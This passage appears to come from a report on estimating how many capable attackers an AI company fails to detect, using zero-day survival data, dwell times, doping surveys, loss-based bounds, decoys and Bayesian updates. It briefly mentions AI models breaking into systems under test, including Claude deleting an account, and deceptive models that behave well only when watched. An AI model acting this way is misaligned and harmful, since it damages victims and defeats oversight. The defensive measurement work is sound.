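To avoid this, the company could choose a random 1% of accounts and keep their full logs for longer, with strict limits on who may read them. Each attacker found in the sample would represent 100 on the service. This would work for ordinary misuse, where even 1% of accounts might include dozens of cases. But if the whole service had only 20 capable attackers, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. To find them later, the company would have to keep far more of its users' conversations, which would intrude much more on their privacy.

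## Secret exploits and long intrusions: what late discovery reveals

When a company finds an attacker, its logs often show when the attack began. The age of that attack is evidence about the ones the company has not found. If attackers usually go unnoticed for a year, about a year's worth of them are active at any moment without anyone knowing. If defenders usually catch them within a day, there are hardly any. In general,

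attacks now running unnoticed = attacks begun per year × average years until discovery

A company that faces 12 attacks a year and takes an average of six months to find each one has about six undiscovered attacks at any given time. This estimate assumes that attacks begin at a steady rate and that the company eventually finds them all. The average delay is also hard to measure because the slowest discoveries have not happened yet.

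### Searching old records for zero-day exploits

Because a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, the maker can't fix it, and antivirus software that looks for known threats has nothing to look for. (Researchers vary in where they draw the line. Some count an exploit as a zero-day until the flaw becomes public, others until a fix is available.)

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for past attacks of this kind that nobody had recognised at the time. They used the antivirus company Symantec's record, going back to February 2008, of programs downloaded on 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share the information. They listed the malicious files known to exploit each of a set of publicly known flaws, then checked whether any of those files had appeared on a computer before the flaw became public.

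"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were made public, 11 of which had not previously been known to be zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 exploits reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. But the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines and escaped detection for more than two months.

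Symantec's analysts had reported 43 zero-days over the same four years. If all seven already-known zero-days were on the analysts' list, the two-list formula used for modern slavery gives 18 × 43 / 7, or about 110 zero-days in total. Chapman's version of the formula gives 104, with a 95% range of roughly 57 to 150. Bilge and Dumitras are a little more cautious, suggesting that there were perhaps more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought.

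The search missed about eight known zero-days a year, partly because it could not detect attacks through web pages or files other than programs, and this makes the estimate too high. The lists are also not independent, because exploits that attackers used widely are more likely to appear on both, and this makes the estimate too low. More importantly, the search could only find exploits for flaws that later became public, so if an attacker used an exploit sparingly and nobody else has found the flaw, it is on neither list.

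The durations are also minimums. For a flaw that became public in August 2008, records that began that February could show at most six months of earlier attacks.

### How long a private stock of exploits stayed secret

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, obtained a list of exploits that were still secret, which defenders almost never have. The data covered 207 exploits and came from a private group of exploit developers. The researchers measured each exploit's lifespan from the day the group found the flaw to the day the flaw became public.

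About 40% of the exploits were no longer secret when the data ended in March 2016. Averaging only their lifetimes would have given too low a figure, because the longest-lived exploits were still secret. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An exploit that is still secret after six years counts as having survived each of those years, even though nobody knows how much longer it will stay secret.

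They applied this to the 127 exploits that had a known birth date and were clearly either alive or dead. The median life was 5.07 years and the average was 6.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter died within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No type of flaw or software made a statistically significant difference in how long an exploit lasted.

To get the average, Ablon and Bogart had to assume a pattern for deaths they had not yet seen. They chose a constant risk, so the share of exploits still secret after t years is

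S(t) = e^(−t / 6.9)

By this formula, outsiders find 13.5% of the flaws in a year. The study's best-known figure, about 5.7%, is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, and it covers a larger stock that includes exploits for flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the software. For a flaw that can still be exploited in current software, 13.5% seems the better estimate. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that more than one party had independently discovered 12.7% of them. The share ranged from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones.

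A software maker can fix a flaw and shut out an intruder without learning that the intruder existed. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits died because the software changed, and a smaller number because someone else checked the code. None of them thought an exploit had died because a customer had used it in an operation.

### What AI has done to these rates

Both studies date from before AI models could find flaws on their own, so their rates describe that earlier period. The most recent full-year count of zero-days used in attacks also mostly predates the change. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

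This stability is hard to interpret because the count includes only exploits that someone detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues think their 14 cases in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, understate the problem, because most of these devices can't run standard detection software. They also suspect that browser exploits fell to less than a tenth of the total partly because attackers had become harder to observe. The count also goes by the year a flaw became public, so an exploit that spies had used since 2022 could appear under 2025.

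The search for flaws sped up sharply in 2026. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared a decade of public records and found 2.3 times as many newly disclosed flaws as in 2025. Where they could date the faulty code, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. If outsiders found privately held flaws 6 to 11 times faster too, RAND's average exploit life of 6.9 years would shrink to between 8 and 14 months. The change is probably smaller for capable attackers, who can keep exploits for the flaws that AI tools are least likely to find.

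Rediscovery is now common enough to annoy the people who handle bug reports. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps with security reports for the Linux operating system, wrote that the team used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that the team now sees different people report the same bug on a daily basis, which "never happened before". Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, warned developers that if they had found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too" (GamingOnLinux, 2026). Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes new Linux documentation saying that several researchers often find the same AI-discovered bug on the same day.

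Some flaws are still hard to rediscover. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten fairly cheap AI models files from real software that contained flaws AI had already found. Together, the models rediscovered most of the flaws, but no single run did. When the models also received some context, all ten found 21 of the flaws and none found 11 others. An attacker who relies on one of the 21 should expect to lose it soon but may keep one of the 11 for years, so an average rediscovery rate would not describe either group. The test was also easier than usual, because the models did not have to work out which files to read.

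Lbath and colleagues also found that the time between a flaw becoming public and the first attack had not noticeably changed. AI's share of the surge is uncertain too. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but many people who use AI may not mention it.

Each time an old flaw becomes public, a security team can search its stored records for attacks that used it, as Bilge and Dumitras did. Teams that do this in 2026 will probably find more past attacks than before, even if attackers aren't using more zero-days.

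### Dwell time in intrusions that somebody found

Dwell time is easier to measure for ordinary intrusions because there are many more of them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that attackers plant on devices that lack standard detection software, averaged 393 days.

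The median dwell time of 14 days covers only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant then investigated. It excludes intruders who are still inside undetected and those who left unnoticed, so it does not imply that defenders find half of all intrusions within two weeks.

The median also depends on how many attackers want their victims to know about the break-in. Attackers told the victim in 14% of the cases, and in 44% of those involving ransomware, which tends to shorten the median regardless of the defenders' skill. Espionage groups, which prefer to stay hidden, made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to espionage and the North Korean workers.

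Better detection can also raise the average dwell time. Suppose a company finds 100 criminals after ten days each, but only five of 20 spies, after a year each. The average dwell time is 27 days. If the company improves and finds all 20 spies after a year each, the average rises to 69 days. A manager who looked only at dwell time would conclude that security had got worse.

Missing logs have the opposite effect. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to show how a BRICKSTORM intruder got in. An investigator who can see only the last 90 days of a 393-day intrusion could easily date its start too late.

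*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the first attack, on average, seven days before a fix becomes available. Even a company that installs every fix on the day it appears therefore needs to check whether someone got in earlier.

### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Some capable groups have stayed hidden much longer than Mandiant's medians. Russian intelligence officers were inside the software company SolarWinds by September 2019. From March 2020 they hid malicious code in updates to its network management software, and about 18,000 customers installed one. The security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, exposed the operation in December 2020 after investigating a break-in on its own network. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds for about 15 months by then. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that they had broken into more deeply.

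Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It used stolen passwords and tools already installed on its victims' computers, so it left few traces. Microsoft and several governments exposed the group in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

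These two cases are famous partly because they were so serious, so we can't infer a typical delay from them. After FireEye published the signs of the SolarWinds intrusion, organisations all over the world could search their own networks for them. The hundred or so discoveries that followed should count as closer to one observation of a long delay than to a hundred, because a single discovery led to the rest.

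### Correcting recent counts

Attack counts for recent periods are too low because some attacks have not been discovered yet. Epidemiologists correct for a similar delay when doctors report cases of a disease weeks after the patients fell ill.

Let F(t) be the chance that defenders find an attack within t years of its start. Suppose they find half of all attacks within a year, so F(1) is 0.5, and a company has found four attacks that began in the past year. Dividing 4 by 0.5 gives 8, but this would be right only if every attack had already had a full year in which to surface. An attack that began last week has had only a week. If attacks begin at a steady rate, the right divisor is the average of F over all ages from zero to one year:

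attacks begun = attacks found / ∫₀¹ F(t) dt

F starts low and reaches 0.5 by the end of the year, so its average is below 0.5 and the answer is more than 8. How much more depends on when in the year discoveries tend to happen.

| When defenders find the half that surface within a year | Average of F | Attacks begun, if four are known |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the first month, then none | 0.48 | 8.3 |
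| At a constant risk of discovery | 0.28 | 14 |
| Evenly over the whole year | 0.25 | 16 |
| None for six months, then evenly | 0.125 | 32 |

All four rows are consistent with half of attacks being discovered within a year, so a company needs to know the whole distribution of delays. The small count adds uncertainty. The 95% Poisson limits for a count of four are 1.1 and 10.2, so the number of attacks in the second row could be from 4 to about 37.

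The correction can also reverse an apparent trend. In this invented example, the risk of discovery is constant and half of attacks are discovered within a year.

| Attacks began | Found so far | Average of F | Estimated number begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the past year | 4 | 0.28 | 14 |
| One to two years ago | 9 | 0.64 | 14 |
| Two to three years ago | 11 | 0.82 | 13 |
| Three to four years ago | 13 | 0.91 | 14 |

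The number of attacks has barely changed, although the raw counts seem to show a fall of more than two thirds. A company can make this table only if it sorts attacks by when they began. Sorting them by when they were found, as annual reports usually do, hides the delay.

F is hard to estimate because a security team knows only about the attacks it has found, whereas Ablon and Bogart also knew about exploits that were still secret and could count them as survivors. Suppose the exploits had appeared evenly over 14 years with an average life of 6.9 years, and Ablon and Bogart had known only about those that had become public. They would have calculated an average life of about 3.3 years. A team that estimates F from its own finds likewise underestimates how long attacks stay hidden, so its F is too large, and dividing by it gives too few attacks.

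A partial remedy is to use only attacks that began long ago, for example at least five years ago. Any discovery that takes up to five years has then had time to happen. Slower discoveries may still be missing. Those attacks also faced the team's old defences, which may have detected attacks much more slowly than its current ones do.

### Attacks that never come to light

Even a perfect record of past delays covers only attacks that defenders eventually find. Let c be the share of attacks that ever come to light, and G(t) the share of those that do so within t years. Then

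F(t) = c · G(t)

The delays in a company's records are evidence about G but not about c. If the company finds half of its eventual discoveries within a year, then G(1) is 0.5. With a constant risk of discovery, the four known attacks imply that about 14 attacks from the past year will eventually be discovered, including those four. The company would have the same records whether there were 14 attacks in total and c was 1, 29 and c was a half, or 144 and c was a tenth.

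Some attacks become impossible to find. An intruder who copies a company's data in a week and then leaves may have a moderate chance of being discovered for the next 90 days, but almost no chance once the company deletes its logs. Software flaws, by contrast, stay in the code until someone removes them, so a constant risk of discovery is a more reasonable assumption for them than for intrusions.

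Seeded test attacks could help estimate c, at least for attackers who are no better at hiding than the testers. Most exercises are too short for this, but a company could leave harmless test intrusions in place for two years, tell almost nobody, and count how many are noticed.

### Is a late find worse than an early one?

Late discovery usually means more damage, because the attacker had more time. It is also often stronger evidence that the company has missed other attackers.

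Suppose a company takes an average of either 30 or 1,000 days to find a capable attacker, but does not know which, and the risk of discovery is constant over time in either case. If four attackers get in each year, the average number active and undetected at any time is about 0.3 with the 30-day average and 11 with the 1,000-day average. Finding an attacker after ten days is about 24 times as likely if the average is 30 days. Finding one after 300 days is about 490 times as likely if the average is 1,000 days, so a single late discovery can be enough to rule out the 30-day average.

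Finding an intruder early is less reassuring than this calculation suggests, because the company may also face more careful attackers who take years to catch. Even a long run of early finds would not rule them out.

If a company finds an old attack through a new search, such as running a better detector over old logs, the delay mainly reflects when it searched. This was the case for the January 2026 break-in by Claude that Anthropic found in August. If a thorough search turns up several old attacks at once, fewer remain hidden, and the company may catch its next attacker much sooner.

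A late find that came from a tip or a lucky accident is more worrying, because the company's own detection may not have improved. Outsiders were the first to alert the victim in 34% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. After such a find, the company should search all the logs it still has for the traces the attacker left. If it finds more intrusions, it was missing a whole group of attackers. If it finds none, that is fairly good evidence that no other attackers used the same methods against it during the period the logs cover, but not evidence about attackers who used different methods.

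## Doping surveys and cybercrime losses: measures that do not depend on catching anyone

Even data that include intrusions discovered years late omit those nobody has discovered. Some measures of crime avoid this problem because they do not depend on finding the offender. In the 1960s, criminologists began conducting large surveys that asked people whether they had been victims of crime. The first national survey, of 10,000 American households, found about twice as much serious crime as the police had recorded.

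If a survey shows how many offenders there are, the detection probability is easy to calculate:

d = offenders caught / offenders according to the survey

Victim surveys work badly for spying and other crimes that the victims don't notice. The alternative is to ask the offenders, if they will tell the truth. Researchers have tried this with elite athletes. Those who dope resemble capable attackers in that they know they may be tested and prepare for it.

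### Asking athletes without learning who doped

In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. They used randomised response, a technique in which chance decides which question each person answers.

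On a tablet computer, each athlete was asked to think of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete had to say whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell between the 11th and the 31st, the athlete had to say whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew whose birthday it was, so nobody else could tell whether a "yes" was an admission of doping or referred to a birthday such as 4 March.

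About a third of birthdays fall in the first ten days of a month, and about half fall between January and June. If π is the share of athletes who doped, and everyone follows the instructions, then

P(yes) = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × π)

Solving for π gives

π = 1.5 × P(yes) − 0.25

The estimates were 43.6% in Daegu (95% interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% in Doha (52.4% to 61.8%). This formula implies that about 46% of the athletes in Daegu answered yes, and that more than a third of those were answering the question about birthdays. The random element makes the estimate less precise. A direct question would have needed fewer than half as many athletes for the same precision, but many athletes would probably have lied.

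According to the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works, 0.5% of drug tests were positive at the World Championships in Daegu, and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. These figures imply 87 dopers for every one that a test would catch in Daegu, and 16 for every one in Doha. The comparison is rough because the survey covered a whole year, while a test detects only what remains in the body that day, although stopping in time is one way athletes beat the tests.

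### A second survey of the same events

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower estimates from another survey at the same two events. In Daegu the same athletes answered both surveys, while in Doha athletes were randomly assigned to one or the other. The second survey showed five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true. Athletes reported only how many of the five were true, and the answers 0 and 5 shared a single button.

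If nobody had doped, the average answer would have been about 2, and doping would have raised it. The averages were 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha. These would imply a negative number of dopers, so many athletes had evidently not followed the instructions.

Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes had ignored the statements and picked one of the three lowest answers at random. In their best fit for Daegu, 31.9% of athletes had done this and 21.2% had doped (interval 9.7% to 32.7%). For Doha, they estimated that 10.6% had doped (1.8% to 19.4%).

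Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, explained the same answers differently. Athletes had to count true statements in their heads and might have left some out, by accident or on purpose. On this assumption, at least 36.7% had doped in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha. The two explanations fit the data about equally well overall. Ulrich and colleagues also simulated data in which 55% of athletes had doped and each true statement had a 75% chance of being counted. Petróczi and colleagues' model fitted these data well but gave an estimate of 11%, which shows that very different populations can produce nearly the same records, as with repeat arrests.

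A question about dietary supplements helps to decide between the two doping estimates. Earlier research had found that about 70% of elite athletes take supplements. For the athletes in Doha, randomised response put the share at 70.1%, while the analysis by Petróczi and colleagues put it at 8.6%. They suggest that athletes may have misunderstood the question, but they also report that about 37% of 653 athletes selected for drug tests had listed supplements taken in the previous few days. The 8.6% covers a whole year, so it is almost certainly far too low. That makes it hard to trust the 10.6% for doping, which came from the same method at the same event.

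Randomised response may have overestimated doping, though. Petróczi and colleagues point out that many births in some countries go unrecorded, and that people often put 1 January on forms when they don't know the date. An athlete who thought of someone with that birthday would get the birthday question and answer yes. If 10% of the athletes in Daegu had done so, the estimate would drop from 43.6% to about 35%. If about 22% had, it would drop to 21.2%. In Doha, about 41% would have had to do so for the estimate to drop to 10.6%, and the same correction would cut estimated supplement use there to about a third, well below the usual 70%.

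Athletes could also avoid the doping question by answering the birthday question instead. This pulls the estimate towards 50%, since half of birthdays fall in the first half of the year. But if 21.2% had really doped in Daegu, an estimate of 43.6% would require about 85% of the athletes to have answered the birthday question, when only a third were supposed to.

Researchers used blood samples as a third measure and estimated that 18% of 569 endurance athletes in Daegu had doped their blood (interval 14% to 22%). The estimate leaves out other kinds of doping and athletes in other events, so it is compatible with any of the survey estimates for Daegu.

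| Measure | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Randomised response | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Randomised response, lowest figure that Ulrich and colleagues consider plausible | 30% | 45% |
| Counting true statements, analysis by Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting true statements, analysis by Ulrich and colleagues | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |
| Blood doping among endurance athletes | 18% | |

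In Daegu, even the lowest estimate is 36 times the share of positive tests. The evidence for Doha is weaker, because the lowest estimate is only three times the share of positive tests and its interval includes 3.6%. Neither event represents sport in general. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies that used similar techniques, mostly on athletes below the top international level. Its estimates for doping in the past year ranged from 8.7% to 15.5%, depending on the type of athlete and sport.

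### Passing a test that you have prepared for

If 21.2% of the athletes in Daegu had doped and 0.5% tested positive, with no false positives, then 20.8% of those who tested negative would also have doped. A negative result would therefore barely lower the probability that an athlete had doped.

The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row while officials caught and disqualified many of his rivals. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career. People in AI safety use his case as a warning about models that appear to behave well. If a developer retrains a deceptive model and then sees fewer deceptive answers, the model may have become more honest, or better at deceiving only when nobody will notice. Similarly, if a security team finds fewer attackers after publishing how it caught the last ones, there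 may be fewer attackers, or they may have learned to avoid detection.

An AI company could not use randomised response to count its own capable attackers, even if they were willing to answer, because there are too few of them. With 10,000 respondents and almost no attackers, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points, so the company could not distinguish 1 attacker in 1,000 from none.

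### The argument that attacks which pay leave losses

Harm can also be evidence of attackers whom defenders never detected. If many capable attackers were going unnoticed, somebody should be losing money or data, so a lack of such losses would suggest that few are being missed.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why so few Internet users came to harm when most of them ignored security advice. In one survey, 90% of people used the same password for several accounts, yet estimates suggested that at least 95% of users went a year without having an account hijacked.

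They answer that criminals who attack huge numbers of strangers must profit on average. Guessing that someone's password is their dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs more than those accounts are worth. If an attack is profitable, the criminal repeats it and others copy it, so it should spread until its victims notice.

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds that worthwhile targets are hard to find. If 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off, he has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Stolen passwords are also hard to turn into money, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Attacks that reach millions of people at little cost avoid the problem of choosing targets, but defenders can easily see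 them.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues against trusting the published estimates of enormous cybercrime losses that seem to contradict this picture, because many of them depend on the answers of one or two people. In a survey of 1,000 people that represents a population of 200 million, each dollar of reported losses adds $200,000 to the estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. Understatements elsewhere can't cancel out a large exaggeration, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

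In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and discarded two answers as mistaken. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, roughly tripling them. The commission's estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. It is hard to believe that identity theft fell by two thirds and then more than tripled.

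Counting victims instead of dollars removes the effect of huge claims, but other errors remain. If victims are five times as likely as other people to answer a survey about a rare crime, the survey will overstate the share of victims about fivefold. And if 1% of people are victims while another 1% make up their answers, up to half of the reported victims may be imaginary.

### Why this is weaker for capable attackers

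Florêncio and Herley make a good case that many loss estimates are too high, but the number of attackers could still be large. A company that doesn't know someone copied its data will report no loss, so a survey can exaggerate the known losses and still miss the hidden ones. Many people can also be harmed even if most users are not. If 5% of the two billion people online at the time had lost control of an account each year, that would have been 100 million people. Florêncio and Herley also note that several attackers may hit the same easy victim, so counting victims could underestimate the number of attackers.

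More importantly, they limit their model to strangers who want money. They exclude "Advanced Persistent Threats", the security industry's term for well-resourced intruders who stay inside a chosen target's network, and anyone who values a target for reasons other than money. Their work therefore supports the claim that few capable attackers go undetected, but only for attackers who seek a profit.

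Even then, an AI company is more worth targeting than an ordinary Internet user. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley explains that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs the value to be visible and concentrated in a few targets. Most people escape such attackers because they aren't worth the trouble, but an AI company with an unreleased model meets both conditions.

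### From visible harm to the number of attackers

The argument becomes more useful as a formula. Let N be the number of attackers a company has not detected, and h the chance that any one of them causes visible harm within a year. "Visible" means that someone notices the harm and can trace it to an attack on the company or through its products. The expected number of attackers who reveal themselves through harm is

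H = N · h

so the estimated number of hidden attackers is

N ≈ H / h

This calculation has the same form as dividing the number of attackers found by d, but h depends mainly on what attackers do with their access, so a company can use it even if its own monitoring is poor. H has to be the number of attackers, not victims, because one criminal may harm thousands of people.

If there has been no visible harm, the Poisson distribution gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 / h, as in the rule of three for audits. The values of h in this table are invented to show how much the limit depends on the attacker's aim.

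| What the attacker does | h | Estimated attackers, if two caused visible harm | Upper limit, if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts files and demands a ransom | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Steals money | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Steals data to sell | 0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| Spies on the company | 0.01 | 200 | 300 |
| Copies an AI model for private use | 0.001 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The bound is tight for extortion because an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid. The bound also works fairly well for stolen money, since most people eventually notice the loss. For spying, a year without visible harm is compatible with no attackers or hundreds. The numbers in the last two rows are large because the absence of harm can't rule out thousands of attackers, not because thousands are likely.

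A company that uses one value of h for all attackers can badly misjudge how many it has missed. Suppose it has missed 8 extortionists with an h of 0.9 and 92 spies with an h of 0.01. About eight of these attackers will cause visible harm in a year, nearly all of them extortionists. If the company divides eight by 0.9, it will conclude that it missed nine attackers instead of 100.

Tracing the harm can reduce h a great deal, especially when the attacker used an AI company's model against someone else. The chance of visible harm is a product:

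h = P(harm occurs) × P(someone notices) × P(investigators trace it)

If a criminal has a 50% chance of causing harm, the victim has an 80% chance of noticing, and investigators have a 10% chance of learning which AI model the criminal used, then h is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04. Each case that investigators trace to the AI company would then represent about 25 attackers. Many victims will never learn whether AI played any part.

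Attackers preparing to act later are the worst case. A group that gains access to a power company to cut off electricity during a future war may do no visible harm for years, as Volt Typhoon's long stay in American networks suggests. Its h is close to zero until it acts. Years without visible harm are therefore very weak evidence about how many such groups have access, and the first visible harm could be severe.

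### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent cases fit the distinction between attackers who need their victims to notice them and those who don't. In Mandiant's investigations from 2025, attackers were about three times as likely to tell the victim about the intrusion in ransomware cases as in cases overall. These cases probably make attackers look more visible than they are, because they include only intrusions that somebody found.

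The break-ins by AI models under test show that a victim may notice little harm. A count based on complaints or reported losses would have missed the company where Claude Opus 4.7 deleted an account. Anthropic did not find GTG-1002 through a reported loss either.

Covert distillation is even harder to detect from losses. If a competitor trains its model on Claude's answers, Anthropic may lose customers over the following years, but it will have trouble separating those losses from losses caused by ordinary competition. An annual total of reported cybercrime losses would leave them out. Such totals also can't show on their own how many attackers there are, because a rise could come from more attackers, larger thefts or better reporting.

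AI may also have weakened the economic side of the argument. Herley treats attacks that require research on each victim as hard to carry out on a large scale, because every additional victim requires more work. Suppose such an attack earns $1,000 from 1 target in 500, or $2 per target on average. If the research costs $20 per target, the attack loses money. If an AI agent can do the research for $1, the attack makes a profit. GTG-1002's campaign needed so little human labour that a fall in costs of this kind is plausible.

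If attacks became cheaper, many people who used to be safe because they weren't worth attacking would be at risk. Victims of theft and extortion would still notice their losses, so profit would still be linked to visible harm. But the finding that at least 95% of users escape account hijacking dates from before 2011 and may no longer hold.

### Making quiet theft visible

A company can raise h by planting things for attackers to steal. Herley suggests creating realistic fake bank accounts so that criminals waste effort on them and make less profit. A company can also leave a fake password among its internal files and set up an alert for anyone who tries to use it. The alert reveals the theft even if nobody saw the intruder take the password and the company has lost nothing.

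Suppose a spy has a 1% chance of causing visible harm in a year and, independently, a 30% chance of setting off a decoy. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − (0.99 × 0.70), or about 31%. After a year with no harm and no alarms, the estimated upper limit on the number of such spies would be about 10, compared with 300 without the decoys.

This depends heavily on the 30%, and the most careful attackers may recognise a decoy or take only what they came for. The company can measure the figure by hiring testers who don't know where the decoys are and counting how many set one off. As with DISA's test attacks, the result will be too high for attackers who are more careful than the testers. The company would also need to keep the decoys secret, because attackers who know about them can prepare, as athletes do for drug tests.

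## How to revise an estimate after finding one capable attacker, or none

When a security team finds one capable attacker in a year, or none, people tend to react in one of three ways. Some think that one catch means many more attackers went undetected. They reason that capable attackers hide well, so catching even one would be surprising unless there were many. If the team finds a tenth of them, for example, one catch suggests about ten attackers in total.

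Others think that few catches mean few attackers, because if dozens were active, several would have slipped up by now. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* supports this with an example from 1942, when Earl Warren, then a senior official in California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But sabotage is more likely to be absent if nobody is planning any, so its absence should have made him less worried. If finding an attacker would raise a team's estimate, finding none must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

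A third reaction is that nothing can be concluded, because the count depends only on the product of the number of attackers and the detection probability d. Waiting for more data may not help. Suppose ten attackers are active every month and a team has a 10% chance of noticing each. Its highest monthly count must eventually reach ten, but *Posterior consistency for n in the binomial (n, p) problem* (Schneider, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues, 2018) cites a calculation that the team would need more than 3,635 counts, or about 300 years, for a 50% chance of noticing at least five in any one month. Better estimators exist, but simulations the paper describes suggest that doubling the number of attackers requires about 16 times as many counts.

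### The update

Each reaction is right under some assumptions, and Bayes' rule shows which. Let λ be the number of capable attackers who arrive per year, as in the first section. The team describes its beliefs about λ before the search with a Gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, whose height at each λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a / b. If the team finds n attackers in T years, the Poisson formula makes the probability of that result proportional to λⁿ · e^(−λdT). Multiplying the two gives

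λ^(a+n−1) · e^(−(b+dT)λ)

This is another Gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + dT in place of b. The new mean is

(a + n) / (b + dT)

The team can think of a as the number of attackers it has already seen and b as the number of years of perfect watching. A year of real watching adds only d to b, because the team sees only a fraction d of what happens.

Suppose the team starts with a = 1 and b = 0.5, which gives a mean of two attackers a year, and then watches for one year. The expected number of attackers it missed that year is the revised mean times 1 − d.

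| Detection probability | Found | New estimate of attackers per year | Average number missed this year | Chance that it missed nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 75% |

Finding one attacker raises the estimate from 2 to 3.33 if detection is weak (d = 0.1), because the team expected to find only 0.2. It lowers the estimate to 1.54 if detection is strong (d = 0.8), because the team expected to find 1.6. In general, the team expects to find (a / b) · d · T attackers, and the estimate rises if it finds more and falls if it finds fewer. At d = 0.5, the team expects to find one, so finding one leaves the estimate unchanged.

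Dividing the number caught by d would have given ten attackers after one catch at d = 0.1, and zero after none. Both answers are too extreme for such a small count because they ignore what the team believed beforehand. The same problem arises in epidemiology, where *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) treats dividing by the reporting probability as a naive correction, even when the probability is known exactly, and models the missed cases directly instead.

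### When each reaction is right

"One catch means many more" is right if the team has good reason to believe d is low and expected to find less than one attacker. Even then, whether there are many more depends partly on the prior, the team's beliefs before the search. In the example, one catch at d = 0.1 gives an estimate of about three hidden attackers instead of nine, because the team started out thinking that ten a year was unlikely.

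A team that catches few attackers can conclude that there are few if d is high and the team knows this from something other than its own catches. When detection is weak, finding none is still evidence of fewer attackers, but it barely changes the estimate. At d = 0.01, a year with no catches lowers the estimate only from 2 to 1.96. Eight years with no catches at d = 0.1 lower the estimate as much as one at d = 0.8.

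A team can draw some conclusions about the split between λ and d if it has tested its detection or can rule out very large numbers of attackers. With no outside information on either λ or d, it can't conclude anything about the split.

### When the detection probability is uncertain

A real team doesn't know d, so a catch is also evidence about how good its detection is. Suppose the team thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8, and has the same prior for λ as before. It would have a 14% chance of finding exactly one attacker if d is 0.1, and a 24% chance if d is 0.8.

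| | Chance that d is 0.8 | Attackers per year | Average number missed this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 50% | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| After finding none | 32% | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| After finding one | 63% | 2.2 | 1.30 |

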